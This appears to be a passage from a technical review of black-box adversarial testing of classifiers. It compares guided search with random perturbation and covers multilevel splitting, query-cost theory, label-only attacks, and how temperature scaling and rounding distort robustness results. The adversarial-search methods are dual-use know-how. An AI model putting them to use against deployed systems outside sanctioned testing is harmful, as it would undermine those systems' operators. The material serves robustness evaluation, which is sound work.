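The value of p can vary widely between inputs, so using its average to estimate the number of queries needed can be misleading. Suppose p is 0.1 for half of the inputs and 0.001 for the other half. The average p is about 0.05, which would imply about 20 queries per failure, but the average number needed is (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505. With a limit of 100 queries per input, the tester would find failures for nearly all of the easy inputs and about a tenth of the hard ones.

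### Splitting the path into stages

Suppose a classifier fails on a six-word text only when each word is replaced by one particular candidate out of ten. A random draw picks all six correctly one time in a million, so random perturbation needs a million queries on average.

Now suppose each correct replacement lowers the model's confidence in the right answer. A guided search can try replacements for the first word until the confidence falls, keep that replacement and move on to the second word. Each word takes ten tries on average, so the whole search takes about 60 queries. Reaching a 95% chance of success takes 103 queries, compared with about three million for random perturbation.

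In general, if stage i succeeds with probability qᵢ on each try, and p is the product of these probabilities, the average costs are

random perturbation: 1/p = 1/(q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ)

guided search: 1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/qₖ.

Guidance replaces a product with a sum. For a one-in-a-million failure and equal stages, the saving depends on the number of stages:

| Stages | Chance of success per try | Average queries |
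|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 300 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 60 |
| 14 | 0.37 | 38 |

The guided search needs the fewest queries here with fourteen stages, and adding more would increase the number again. If the number of stages is always chosen to minimize queries, making the failure a thousand times rarer adds only about 19 queries to the guided search, but random perturbation needs a thousand times as many.

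Real stages are rarely equally hard, and the hardest one takes most of the queries. Three stages with a success probability of 0.1 and one with 0.001 also have a combined probability of one in a million, but they take 1,030 queries on average. The figure of 60 also applies only if the search works through the words in order. If it picks a word at random for every try, more and more tries go to words that are already right, and the average rises to 147.

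Researchers use the same sum to analyse evolutionary algorithms, under the name "fitness levels". *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) explains that the times for the levels add up because the search never returns to a level it has left. *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) notes that the sum assumes the worst case, in which the search visits every level. The sum is therefore an upper bound, since a lucky change can skip some levels.

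### What the sum assumes

The sum holds only if partial progress shows in the score, the search can keep that progress, and it leads to a failure. If the score doesn't change until all six replacements are in place, it can't guide the search. The search can keep its progress only if the edit set allows enough changes, so a limit of five changed words excludes a failure that needs six.

A less obvious problem is that a search can make progress and then get stuck. Suppose half of all searches get stuck after three of the six stages, and the tester restarts after 50 queries without improvement. On average, one search gets stuck for each one that succeeds. The stuck search uses 30 + 50 = 80 queries and the successful one uses 60, so a success takes 140 queries on average. That is still far below a million, but it depends on the restarts making different early choices, because a search that always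 picks the same first edit will get stuck in the same place.

### The same idea in rare-event simulation

Multilevel splitting, which goes back to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951, estimates the probability of a rare event by splitting the event into stages. It writes the small probability as a product of conditional probabilities. *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes each of these conditional events as much easier to realise than the rare event itself.

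Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, applied the method to neural networks. For an image classifier, the score is the margin. With their main settings, it works like this:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the edit set and score them all.
2. Set a threshold that only the tenth closest to failure pass, so this stage has a probability of 0.1.
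3. Copy the inputs that passed until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls back behind the threshold.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the threshold reaches the point of failure. The product of the shares that passed is an estimate of p.

One experiment compared splitting with independent random draws on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, using 172 properties that the network was known to violate for some inputs. Splitting found a violation of every property. Ten billion random draws found none for eight of the properties with the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for a run with random draws.

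Splitting is inefficient if the tester wants only one failure. Moving 10,000 inputs by 1,000 steps takes ten million model runs per stage, or about 60 million for a one-in-a-million failure. Random perturbation would find one after a million runs on average. At these settings, splitting finds a first failure sooner only when failures are rarer than about one in a hundred million. The extra runs produce an accurate estimate of p, which an accept-or-reject search doesn't provide. A search for one failure can take far fewer runs because it follows a single input.

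The product of conditional probabilities is exact for any score, even a poor one. Step 3 is the difficult part because its random steps must produce a fair sample of the inputs beyond the threshold. *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves that the estimate is unbiased when this sampling is perfect. In practice, Webb and colleagues needed more steps for small colour photos than for handwritten digits, which have about a quarter as many input values. They also had to add a stopping rule, because the basic method never ends if no failure exists.

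### Overhead and the break-even point

A guided search may need more than one query to judge each proposed change. If c is the number of queries per comparison, guidance is cheaper on average when

c × (1/q₁ + 1/q₂ + … + 1/qₖ) < 1/p.

Queries spent on preparation, such as ranking the words, also count on the left-hand side. When the model returns a margin, c is 1, because the search has already scored the current version. c is 2 if the tester must prompt the model twice per version, and 20 if the tester estimates confidence from 20 repeated answers. Noisy scores can require many more repeats.

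With stages that each succeed once in ten tries, the average costs are:

| p | Stages | Guided, c = 1 | Guided, c = 2 | Guided, c = 20 | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 6 | 60 | 120 | 1,200 | 1,000,000 |

The rarer failures are, the more queries a guided search can therefore use for scoring and still need fewer in total than random perturbation. At p = 0.1, random perturbation needs ten queries on average. Ranking 20 words by deletion takes 20 queries before the search makes its first edit, and random perturbation would have an 88% chance of finding a failure within that many queries. If the full ranked search with five edits always used its maximum of 71 queries and succeeded, it would need fewer queries on average than random perturbation only for p below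 0.014.

### Why random noise is weak in high dimensions

Random noise rarely finds failures on a photo with d = 150,528 values. To see why, suppose the margin changes at a steady rate along any straight line near the original image. The effect of changing the image then depends on the length of the change and on the cosine of the angle between its direction and the direction of steepest descent, which is opposite to the gradient. The cosine is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when the change has no effect on the margin.

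The squared cosines between one direction and d perpendicular axes add up to 1, so by symmetry the average squared cosine between a random direction and the gradient is 1/d. A typical cosine has a size of about 1/√d, or 1/388 for a 224×224 color image, and half of all random directions raise the margin instead of lowering it. To make the model fail, random noise usually has to be hundreds of times longer than the shortest change that would do so.

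Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the ratio of the random noise needed to mislead a classifier to the smallest change that misleads it grows with √d, where d is the number of input values, provided that the boundary between the correct class and the others is nearly flat. They put the ratio at about 400 for ImageNet photos. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a smaller example, in which a linear classifier with 2,500 input values tolerated random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest change that misled it.

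The same geometry gives p for noise of a given length. For large d, the cosine of a random direction closely follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Noise that is k times as long as the shortest failing change works only if its cosine is at least 1/k:

| Length of the noise, relative to the shortest failing change | Chance of failure per draw | Average draws |
|---|---|---|
| 388 times | 16% | 6 |
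| 194 times | 2.3% | 44 |
| 78 times | 3 in 10 million | 3 million |
| 39 times | 1 in 10²³ | 10²³ |

Random perturbation needs about seven times as many queries when the relative length of the noise is halved from 388 to 194. If the relative length is halved from 78 to 39, random perturbation needs too many queries to be practical.

A step-by-step search like SimBA can combine many poor directions into a good one. Under the steady-slope assumption, either a small random step or its opposite always lowers the margin. After T steps, the total change is only about √T times as long as one step, but the reductions in the margin add up in full. The cosine between the total change and the best direction is therefore about 0.8 × √(T/d). It reaches 0.1 after 2,400 steps, or roughly 3,600 queries. At that point, a change ten times as long as the shortest successful one is enough to make the model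 fail. Random noise of that length would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁰ draws.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied searches limited to m randomly chosen dimensions, which fall between random noise and the best possible change. They showed that the shortest failing change within those dimensions is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest overall, or ten times as long when m is a hundredth of d. In tests on four image classifiers, the average measured length was within 10% of this prediction, even at that ratio. The step-by-step search above explores T dimensions in T steps, and its change is only about 25% longer than the best one available in those dimensions.

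These figures apply to unstructured noise. Drawing the perturbations in a better way can raise p enormously, as Square Attack's initial stripes do on VGG-16. The problem is also smaller for short texts, because they contain few words to change.

### Where the advantage disappears

Lehre and Oliveto (2017), in *Theoretical Analysis of Stochastic Search Algorithms*, analyse a simple accept-or-reject search on artificial problems that isolate what can go wrong. An input is a row of n switches. At each step, the search flips each switch independently with probability 1/n and keeps the result if it scores at least as well as the previous input.

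Guidance has no advantage over independent draws when every setting except the failure gets the same score. Suppose there are 20 switches, which give 2²⁰, or about a million, settings, and only one fails. Testing any other setting doesn't show where the failure is. A classifier that returns the same score until its answer flips would have this effect.

In another problem, the search reaches a local minimum, where every small change makes the score worse. To get past it, the search has to make several changes at once. If it must flip the last three wrong switches out of 20 together, it needs between 8,000 and about 22,000 queries on average. A search that flips only one switch at a time never gets past the minimum. In text, "charming" and "funny" can create a local minimum when either word alone is enough to keep a review positive.

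A misleading score is worse than a flat one. On a "trap" function, the score leads the search away from the only solution, and the expected number of queries grows as nⁿ, where n is the number of switches. For 20 switches, that is about 10²⁶ queries, while independent uniform draws need about a million. A tester who suspects a trap can alternate guided queries with random draws, which keeps the expected total to at most about twice what the faster method would need alone.

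#### Waiting for answers

Guidance can also save queries without saving time. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* that a tester can send independent random inputs in parallel. A guided search has to wait for each answer, because the answer determines which input to build on next.

Suppose the model takes 2 seconds to respond and accepts 100 queries at once. At p = 0.001, random perturbation finds a failure in about 21 seconds on average. A guided search with three stages, each with a 0.1 chance of success per query, needs only 30 queries on average, but sending them one after another takes a minute. For a one-in-a-million failure, guided search is faster. Six such stages take two minutes, while random perturbation takes about five and a half hours.

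The guided search can also run queries in parallel within a stage. If it sends 100 proposals at once and keeps the best, it will almost certainly pass a stage with q = 0.1 in one round. Six stages then take about 12 seconds but use 600 queries instead of 60. Deletion rankings can run in parallel too, because no deletion depends on the result of another. The stages must still run one after another, so random perturbation is faster when the tester can send close to 1/p queries at once.

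### Known convergence rates

Zeroth-order optimization is the study of searches that use only a function's value, not its gradient. Results in this field show how the number of queries grows with the number of input values d and the required precision τ.

Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization*, analyse a method close to SimBA. It always tests both a random step and its opposite, and keeps the better one if it improves on the current point. Leaving out constants, its cost is:

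| Function | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, any shape | Gradient smaller than τ | d/τ² |
| Smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) | Within τ of the lowest value | d/τ |
| Smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount) | Within τ of the lowest value | d × log(1/τ) |

These rates assume exact values. If the values contain random noise, the known number of queries for smooth functions of any shape rises to d/τ⁴, so halving τ takes 16 times as many queries instead of four times as many.

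The factor d arises because each query returns one number instead of a gradient with d components. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (Xia and Yuan, 2026) proves that no method can avoid this factor in the worst case for smooth functions, convex or not, with or without noise, when d is large enough relative to the precision. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion, up to logarithmic factors, for convex functions with exact values. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) gives a factor of √d in the error after a fixed number of queries. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries, reaching the same error as with gradients takes d times as many queries.

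None of these rates guarantees that the search will find a failure. For functions of any shape, the theorem only guarantees reaching a point where the gradient is small, and the original input may already be one. If a two-class model is 99.99% confident, the softmax function shrinks the gradient of the probability to about a ten-thousandth of the gradient of the logit margin, so the search could satisfy the theorem without changing the image.

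The theorems in the table also let the search move anywhere, as does the convergence proof by Andriushchenko and colleagues, but a tester has to stay within the edit set. The theorems require a smooth function, which rules out many networks with sharp bends in their output, and they don't cover word substitutions.

The rates also describe the hardest functions of each type, so they are poor predictions for a particular model. Square Attack's average of 73 queries against ResNet-50 is far below d, partly because the search only had to push the margin below zero. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) gives a more general reason why d can overstate the number of queries needed. For some functions, that number depends on an effective dimension, which can be much smaller than d when the function curves strongly in only a few directions.

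## What do direct comparisons with random perturbation show?

In direct comparisons, guided search usually beats random perturbation, but sometimes by a small factor, and in a few cases it loses. Such comparisons are rare. Most papers compare one guided search with another, which can't show how much guidance itself contributes. When papers do include a random control, the guided search often uses signals besides confidence.

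### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Both methods should use the same model, edit set, starting inputs, query budget and stopping rule. In the text-search benchmark, the edit set affected success rates more than the choice of search method did.

How well a search performs depends partly on the starting images and the model. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 29 query-based image searches in one shared code base. They found that images far from the model's decision boundary, where its answer changes, took more queries across methods. An easy set of images therefore makes any search look fast. Newer networks such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 resisted the searches better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, which many older tests used.

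The budget should count every call to the model, including those used to rank words or get a confidence level. The methods being compared should also use the same stopping rule, because some searches continue after the first failure to look for a smaller change to the input.

Both methods depend on chance, so the tester needs enough inputs and several random seeds. If guided search succeeds on 60 of 100 inputs and random perturbation on 50, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could easily explain it. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error is about 2.2 points.

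Even a fair comparison of this kind doesn't isolate the effect of the confidence score, because a guided search may also propose better changes than random perturbation does. To separate the two effects, the tester can rerun the search but accept proposals at random, at about the same rate as before. This version builds up changes in the same way without using the model's confidence. None of the studies below includes this control.

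### Why average query counts mislead

Papers often report the average number of queries in successful searches, which can make a better search look worse. Suppose half of the inputs are easy and half are hard, and the budget is 1,000 queries. Searches A and B both succeed on each easy input after 10 queries. A fails on every hard input, while B succeeds on each one after 500 queries. A therefore averages 10 queries per success and B averages 255, although B does at least as well as A on every input.

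The same bias affects the average size of a change. *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) introduced a search for changes that make image classifiers fail, and a revised version of the paper compared it with NES on small colour photos. NES succeeded on 52.8% of the images with an average change of 1.24%, while DeepSearch succeeded on all of them with an average of 1.64%. On the images where both succeeded, DeepSearch's average was 1.2%, slightly below that of NES. DeepSearch's overall average was higher because it included the images on which NES had failed.

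Restricting the comparison to shared successes removes this bias but leaves out the harder inputs. Each failed search can instead be counted at the full budget. The averages in the example then become 505 for A and 255 for B, which puts them in the right order, but these figures depend on the budget. With a budget of 100, neither search succeeds on the hard inputs, and both average 55.

A curve of success rate against budget avoids the problem. Let S(b) be the share of inputs on which the search has found a failure after at most b queries. The average with failures counted at the full budget B is then

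Σ (1 − S(b)), summed over b from 0 to B − 1,

which is the area above the curve. A single average therefore compresses the whole curve into one number and hides any point where two curves cross. Such crossings are common when one search spends its first queries on preparation and another starts trying edits at once.

### Screw detection on a laptop-repair robot

In *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026) tested vision software that finds screws so a robot can remove them when taking used laptops apart. The software uses an object detector, which returns a box, a class label and a confidence score for each object it finds. A detector can mislabel an object, as a classifier can, but it can also miss the object, put the box in the wrong place or return conflicting predictions for it.

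Each edit adds a soft-edged spot of colour to the photo. Seven numbers describe the spot: two for its position, one for its radius, one for how quickly it fades towards the edge, and one for the shift in each of the three colours. The centre must lie on or near a labelled object, and no colour may shift by more than 48 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The guided search, PROBE, uses an evolutionary algorithm called NSGA-II, which handles several objectives without combining them into one score. It prefers candidates that no other candidate beats on one objective while matching them on the rest. These are called Pareto-optimal. PROBE tries to lower three quantities:

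- the average confidence of correct detections
- the average overlap between the predicted boxes and the true ones
- the size of the change, which is the share of pixels affected multiplied by the strength of the change relative to the maximum

Random search drew spots uniformly from the same edit set. Both methods had 20,000 evaluations per image in each run, and the researchers repeated every run ten times. They tested three detectors, trained on different sets of photos, on a total of 802 images.

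| Detector's training photos | Failure rate, guided | Failure rate, random | Ratio | Average size of failing change, guided | Average size of failing change, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% | 2.7 | 0.0112 | 0.0152 |
| Screws and non-screw objects | 23.3% | 6.4% | 3.6 | 0.0135 | 0.0218 |
| Extended with screw fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% | 6.9 | 0.0039 | 0.0152 |

The failure rate here is the share of returned changes that made the detector fail. PROBE returned up to 40 changes per image in each run, including some very small ones that caused no failure, because it was searching for a range of trade-offs between damage and size. The ratios therefore don't show how many queries guidance saves or how many more images it finds failures on. In 20,000 random draws, a tester has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure even if only 0.015% of draws cause one.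 So random search may have found failures on many of the same images, but Isaku and colleagues don't report this comparison.

The ratio is larger for the detectors that fail less often under random search. The order was the same in a separate test on 25 new photos, with ratios of 1.8, 3.2 and 22. This fits the prediction from probability that guidance helps more when failures are rare, although three detectors from one robot are limited evidence.

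The smaller changes are less impressive because PROBE searched for small changes. On the third detector, its average failing change was about a quarter as large as random search's. But if we pick one failing change from each method at random, PROBE's is smaller only about 59% of the time. A minority of very large changes from random search probably accounts for much of the difference in averages.

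### How much of the gain comes from confidence?

The robot study doesn't show whether the confidence objective helps the search, because Isaku and colleagues never ran PROBE without it. Box overlap also guides the search, and a tester can calculate it without a confidence score.

Results on the third detector give some evidence that overlap matters. PROBE had its largest advantage over random search on this detector, even though 91.0% of the returned changes that didn't make it fail moved its confidence by 0.01 or less. Its most common failure was a misplaced box, averaging 2.7 per image, compared with 1.8 wrong labels. On the other two detectors, most of the returned changes that didn't cause a failure moved confidence by more than 0.01, and wrong labels were the most common failure, so confidence may have contributed more there.

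*TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) separated its signals more carefully, but confidence wasn't one of the main ones. It searches for combinations of corruptions that a model handles badly. For images, the four corruptions are speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation, each with six levels from 0 (off) to 5, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. Each evaluation applies one combination to an entire test set, which means 10,000 model responses on the image benchmark.

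TESTNAV also uses NSGA-II. It tries to lower accuracy while keeping the corrupted inputs similar to the originals, a property the researchers call fidelity. There are only 1,296 combinations, so the researchers evaluated all of them in advance and identified every Pareto-optimal one. Each test had between 12 and 30 of these, and the researchers measured how quickly each search found them.

The tests covered images, pairs of questions and two sets of programming problems, with two measures of fidelity for each. The score in the table is the share of targets found so far, averaged over all 1,296 evaluations. A random order should score about 0.5, since it finds the targets at a steady rate.

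| Search | What guides it | Score across the eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| TESTNAV | accuracy loss and fidelity, kept separate | 0.646–0.730 |
| Greedy | the lower of accuracy loss and fidelity | 0.464–0.783 |
| Genetic | the lower of accuracy loss and fidelity | 0.540–0.767 |
| Fidelity only | similarity to the original inputs | 0.612–0.771 |
| Accuracy loss only | the model's errors | 0.185–0.384 |
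| Random order | nothing | 0.490–0.526 |

The search guided only by fidelity beats random order in every test without using the model's answers, since fidelity measures only the similarity between two inputs. Much of the advantage over random order in this experiment could therefore come from knowing which inputs still look realistic. The definition of the targets favours this search, because fidelity is one of the two quantities that make a combination Pareto-optimal. Still, the result shows that beating a random control isn't enough to prove that the model's responses helped.

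In a separate test on images, Arif and colleagues guided the search with seven signals, one at a time. One was DeepGini, an existing method for choosing test inputs that gives priority to those on which the model has low confidence. The others included how much of the network an input activates. With one measure of fidelity, TESTNAV eventually found 99.3% of the targets, while the best of the seven signals, which measures activation, found 90.0%. DeepGini found no more than that. With the other measure, the activation signal matched TESTNAV's 99.3%.

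This is weak evidence against using confidence to find failures, because the targets also had to look realistic and DeepGini doesn't measure realism. It also tested average uncertainty over a collection of corrupted images, whereas the searches in earlier sections lower the model's confidence in the right answer for one input. A closer test would compare confidence combined with fidelity against TESTNAV's combination of accuracy loss and fidelity.

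TESTNAV's scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried 64 settings on the same four benchmarks they used for the comparison and chose the one that worked best. They ran the genetic search with the settings chosen for TESTNAV instead of tuning it separately. Even so, TESTNAV had the highest score in only three of the eight tests.

### When random perturbation matches or beats guidance

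#### Large changes

Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSearch with naive fuzzing, which draws random images within the allowed distance of the original. DeepSearch tests each pixel value at its lowest and highest permitted settings to find which brings the model closer to an error, then moves all the values to those settings at once. The single-step version stops there, while the iterative version repeats the measurements from the new image until the model fails or the search reaches its limit on rounds.

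On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos, once each value could change by more than 24 on a scale of 0 to 255, naive fuzzing with 6,000 draws became more effective than single-step DeepSearch, a single step along an estimated gradient, and FGSM, which takes a single step along the model's true gradient. A version of fuzzing that keeps the images with the best scores overtook all three at a limit of 16, so using the scores seems to have helped.

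A single-step search measures the model's behavior near the original photo, then tries only one altered image. When the permitted change is large, those measurements may no longer apply to the altered image. Fuzzing tries thousands of random changes, and a large one is more likely to cause an error than a small one.

Measuring again solves most of this problem. Iterative DeepSearch made the model fail on nearly all CIFAR-10 photos at distances above 4, while fuzzing became competitive with the single-step methods only at much larger distances. Iterative DeepSearch usually needed three or four rounds. A CIFAR-10 photo has 3,072 values, so at one query per value, those rounds take roughly 9,000 to 12,000 queries, more than the 6,000 random draws.

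The result for handwritten digits is better evidence that guidance helps. A digit image has only 784 values, so three or four rounds take about 2,400 to 3,100 queries. Naive fuzzing was much less effective on the digits than on the colour photos, while iterative DeepSearch succeeded on nearly all the digits when each value could change by more than 0.2 on a scale of 0 to 1.

#### Small edit sets

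Guidance can't save many evaluations when the tester can try every combination. In the tests by Arif and colleagues, random search without repeats finds every target within 1,296 evaluations, the total number of combinations. It needs about 1,250 evaluations on average to find all 27 targets in one of the image tests. TESTNAV found complete sets of targets after evaluating between 35.8% and 89.3% of the combinations, or about 460 to 1,160. These savings are useful if each evaluation takes 10,000 model responses, but they are far smaller than the factor of thousands that is possible when failures are rare and the edit set is huge.

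A random order also reaches targets across the whole range, so it can't get stuck in one part of it. The greedy search looks for combinations that do fairly well on both accuracy loss and fidelity, so it can spend a long time near the middle of the range, while many of the targets are extreme on one or the other. On the image benchmark with one measure of fidelity, the greedy search scored 0.464 and the random order scored 0.503.

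The search guided only by accuracy loss did worse than random order in every test. It quickly found the combinations that reduced the model's accuracy most, but because it had no objective or limit for fidelity, these often changed the inputs beyond what a tester would consider realistic.

#### Fragile models

Random changes can do almost as well as guided ones on a model that fails easily. The robot study tested changes created for one detector on another. Random changes created for the detector trained with fixtures made it fail only 0.7% of the time, but made the most fragile detector fail 13.2% of the time. Changes from PROBE, guided by the fixture detector's responses, made the fragile one fail 18.4% of the time. Guidance was 22 times as effective as random search on the fixture detector, which PROBE had queried, but only 1.4 times as effective on the fragile one.

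On an image where 13.2% of random changes cause a failure, random perturbation finds one in about eight queries on average, so guiding the search by confidence can save only a few queries.

#### Small budgets

Many guided searches begin with random inputs, so they have no advantage over random search until they use the responses to those inputs. PROBE draws its first 40 candidates at random from the edit set, so if the tester has only 40 queries per image, it is the same as random search. TESTNAV starts with 110 random combinations, which is 8.5% of those available.

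Other searches spend their first queries on preparation, such as ranking words, and random perturbation can find failures during that time.

### What the score adds to the label

A tester who sees only labels can still do better than random perturbation. Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2018, starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. It takes a small random step sideways and another towards the original photo. If the model's answer is still wrong, the search keeps the new image, and otherwise it returns to the previous one. The tester measures progress by the distance from the original photo, which can be calculated without the model.

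HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, uses labels to estimate which direction leads away from the right answer:

1. Start with an image that the model gets wrong, and repeatedly halve the line between it and the original until the search has located the decision boundary. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line.
2. Add many small random patterns to the image at the boundary, one at a time, and query the model with each.
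3. Add together the patterns that gave a wrong answer and subtract those that gave the right one. The result points roughly into the region of wrong answers.
4. Take a step in that direction, then search along the line back towards the original for a closer point on the boundary. Repeat from step 2.

The estimate in step 3 resembles NES, except that it weights every pattern equally, however much the pattern changes the score. This loses little information at the boundary. If the boundary is nearly flat, the patterns come from a normal distribution, and there are many more dimensions than patterns, a label-only estimate needs about π/2, or 1.6, times as many patterns as NES to find an equally good direction.

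A label-only search needs more queries mainly because it has to find the boundary and stay on it. Away from the boundary, adding almost any small pattern leaves the label unchanged, so the labels don't show which direction to search in, while a score can still show a small improvement. The label-only search must also use queries to return to the boundary after each step.

The gap between published methods can be much larger than a factor of 1.6. Ilyas and colleagues found a factor of about 230, but their label-only search estimated scores from noisy copies of the image instead of searching along the decision boundary. Their gap therefore reflects inefficient use of labels as well as the missing scores.

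#### Comparing the two kinds of search

BlackboxBench lets testers run score-based and label-only searches on the same images and models, with the same limits on the size of the change, but the two kinds of search solve different problems. A score-based search starts from an image the model classifies correctly and looks for a change within the limit that makes the model fail. A label-only search usually starts from a misclassified image outside the limit and tries to move it closer to the original. A fair comparison would count a label-only search as successful only when its image comes within the limit, and would plot success against query budget for both.

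Zheng and colleagues rank score-based and label-only methods separately, so their main results don't include a single figure for how much scores help. Among score-based methods, MCG performed best overall. Square Attack was the best of those that rely on random proposals, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate gradients without a second model. Among label-only methods, CISA performed best overall, and RayS was the best of those that use random search.

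Both overall winners, MCG and CISA, also use a second model that the tester has full access to, so comparing them would mix the value of scores with the value of that model's gradients. Square Attack and RayS are a better comparison because neither needs a second model, but they still propose different kinds of changes to the input. To measure the value of the score alone, a tester would have to keep the proposals fixed across two runs and hide the scores in one.

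### The comparisons side by side

The table includes only tests with a random or label-only control. Query counts and failure rates in different rows aren't comparable, because each study defines success differently.

| Setting | Signal | Control | Budget | Result, guided against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screw detection, three detectors (Isaku and colleagues) | Confidence, box overlap and size of change | Random search | 20,000 evaluations per image and run, for both | 26.3%, 23.3% and 10.4% of returned changes cause a failure, against 9.9%, 6.4% and 1.5% |
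| Combined corruptions, eight tests (Arif and colleagues) | Accuracy loss and fidelity | Random order | Scored over 1,296 combinations | Scores of 0.646–0.730 against 0.490–0.526 |
| The same eight tests | Accuracy loss only | Random order | Scored over 1,296 combinations | Scores of 0.185–0.384 against 0.490–0.526 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, changes above 24 (Zhang and colleagues) | Class scores, measured once | Naive fuzzing | About 3,000 queries against 6,000 draws | Fuzzing finds more failures |
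| Digits and CIFAR-10 photos (Zhang and colleagues) | Class scores, measured repeatedly | Naive fuzzing | Different for each method | Guided search finds more failures |
| ImageNet photos, targeted task (Ilyas and colleagues) | All class scores | Label-only search | Different for each method | 99.2% success at a median of 11,550 queries, against 90% at about 2.7 million |

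## What happens when the confidence is badly calibrated, rounded or noisy?

A search can work well with badly calibrated confidence unless the miscalibration changes how edited versions of one input rank, or squeezes their scores so close together that rounding or noise hides the differences.

### When scaling changes the order

Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a positive number T before softmax turns them into probabilities. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The model's answer stays the same because the division doesn't change which logit is largest.

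With two classes and a logit margin of m, the probability of the right class is

1 / (1 + exp(−m/T)).

This rises with m at every temperature, so scaling doesn't change which edits the search keeps.

With three classes the order can reverse. Suppose two edits to the same input produce these logits, with the right class listed first:

| Logits after the edit | Logit margin | Probability of the right class, T = 1 | Probability of the right class, T = 0.5 |
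|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4, −10) | 1 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| (5, 3.5, 3.5) | 1.5 | 0.691 | 0.909 |

Suppose one edit raises a single rival class's logit to 4, and another raises two rivals' logits to more moderate values. At a temperature of 1, a search that lowers the right class's probability picks the second edit, because the two moderate rivals together take more probability than the one strong rival. At 0.5, the strongest rival counts for more, so the search picks the first edit. A search that uses the logit margin picks the first edit at both temperatures, because scaling divides both edits' margins by the same number.

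At very high temperatures the softmax function is almost a straight line. With C classes, a logit of z for the right class and an average logit of z̄, the probability of the right class is roughly

(1/C) × [1 + (z − z̄)/T].

A search on an extremely underconfident model closes the gap between the right class's score and the average score across classes, so it can waste edits on raising the scores of classes that have no chance of becoming the model's prediction.

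A tester who receives all the probabilities with enough digits can avoid these problems by using the logarithms of the probabilities to recover the scaled logit margin, as ZOO does. With three or more classes, a margin computed directly from the probabilities can still change the ranking of edits.

### When the digits run out

In a two-class model, logit margins of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.99966. A service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 for both, and the score doesn't fall to 0.99 until the margin drops below about 5.3. If the search starts at a margin of 10 and each useful edit lowers it by 1, the score doesn't change until five useful edits are combined. If one candidate in ten is useful for each of five words, a random draw picks useful candidates for all five about once in 100,000 tries. Rounding to four decimals instead would separate the two margins, as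 1.0000 and 0.9997.

At a temperature of 0.1, the same margins become 100 and 80, and both probabilities are so close to 1 that a computer rounds them to exactly 1. This happens once the scaled margin exceeds about 37 with standard 64-bit numbers, or about 17 with 32-bit numbers.

Computers can store much smaller differences near zero than near one. The losing class's log-probabilities, about −100 and −80, therefore remain distinguishable even when the winning class's probability appears not to change. A tester who can request the losing class's log-probability can use it to guide the search.

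### Overconfidence that looks like robustness

Raina and colleagues tested how extreme confidence affects searches for text that makes a model fail. They trained DeBERTa, a language model suited to classification, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They then made versions that differed only in temperature. One version gave its chosen label an average probability of 99.98%, and another gave it 50.00007%. All versions gave the same labels and were right on 88.96% of the unedited reviews.

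The table shows the accuracy that remained after four text searches. DeepWordBug edits characters, and BAE uses BERT to suggest new words.

| Search | Normal model | Overconfident | Overconfident, then recalibrated | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 17.82% | 20.98% |
| PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 20.45% | 25.17% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 21.64% | 32.18% |
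| BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.39% | 31.21% |

Against TextFooler, the overconfident model looks three times as robust as the normal one, although exactly the same texts mislead both. To recalibrate the overconfident model, the researchers chose the temperature that gave the best probabilities on a set of labelled reviews. They ran the searches on the recalibrated copy, then tried the resulting texts on the original.

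Overconfidence can also arise by accident. One adversarial training method, which trains a model on deliberately misleading inputs, rescaled every training step and produced a model with an average confidence of 99.97%. The model's accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.54% before recalibration and 18.36% after, about the same as with ordinary training. Without recalibration, a team would have wrongly reported a large gain in robustness.

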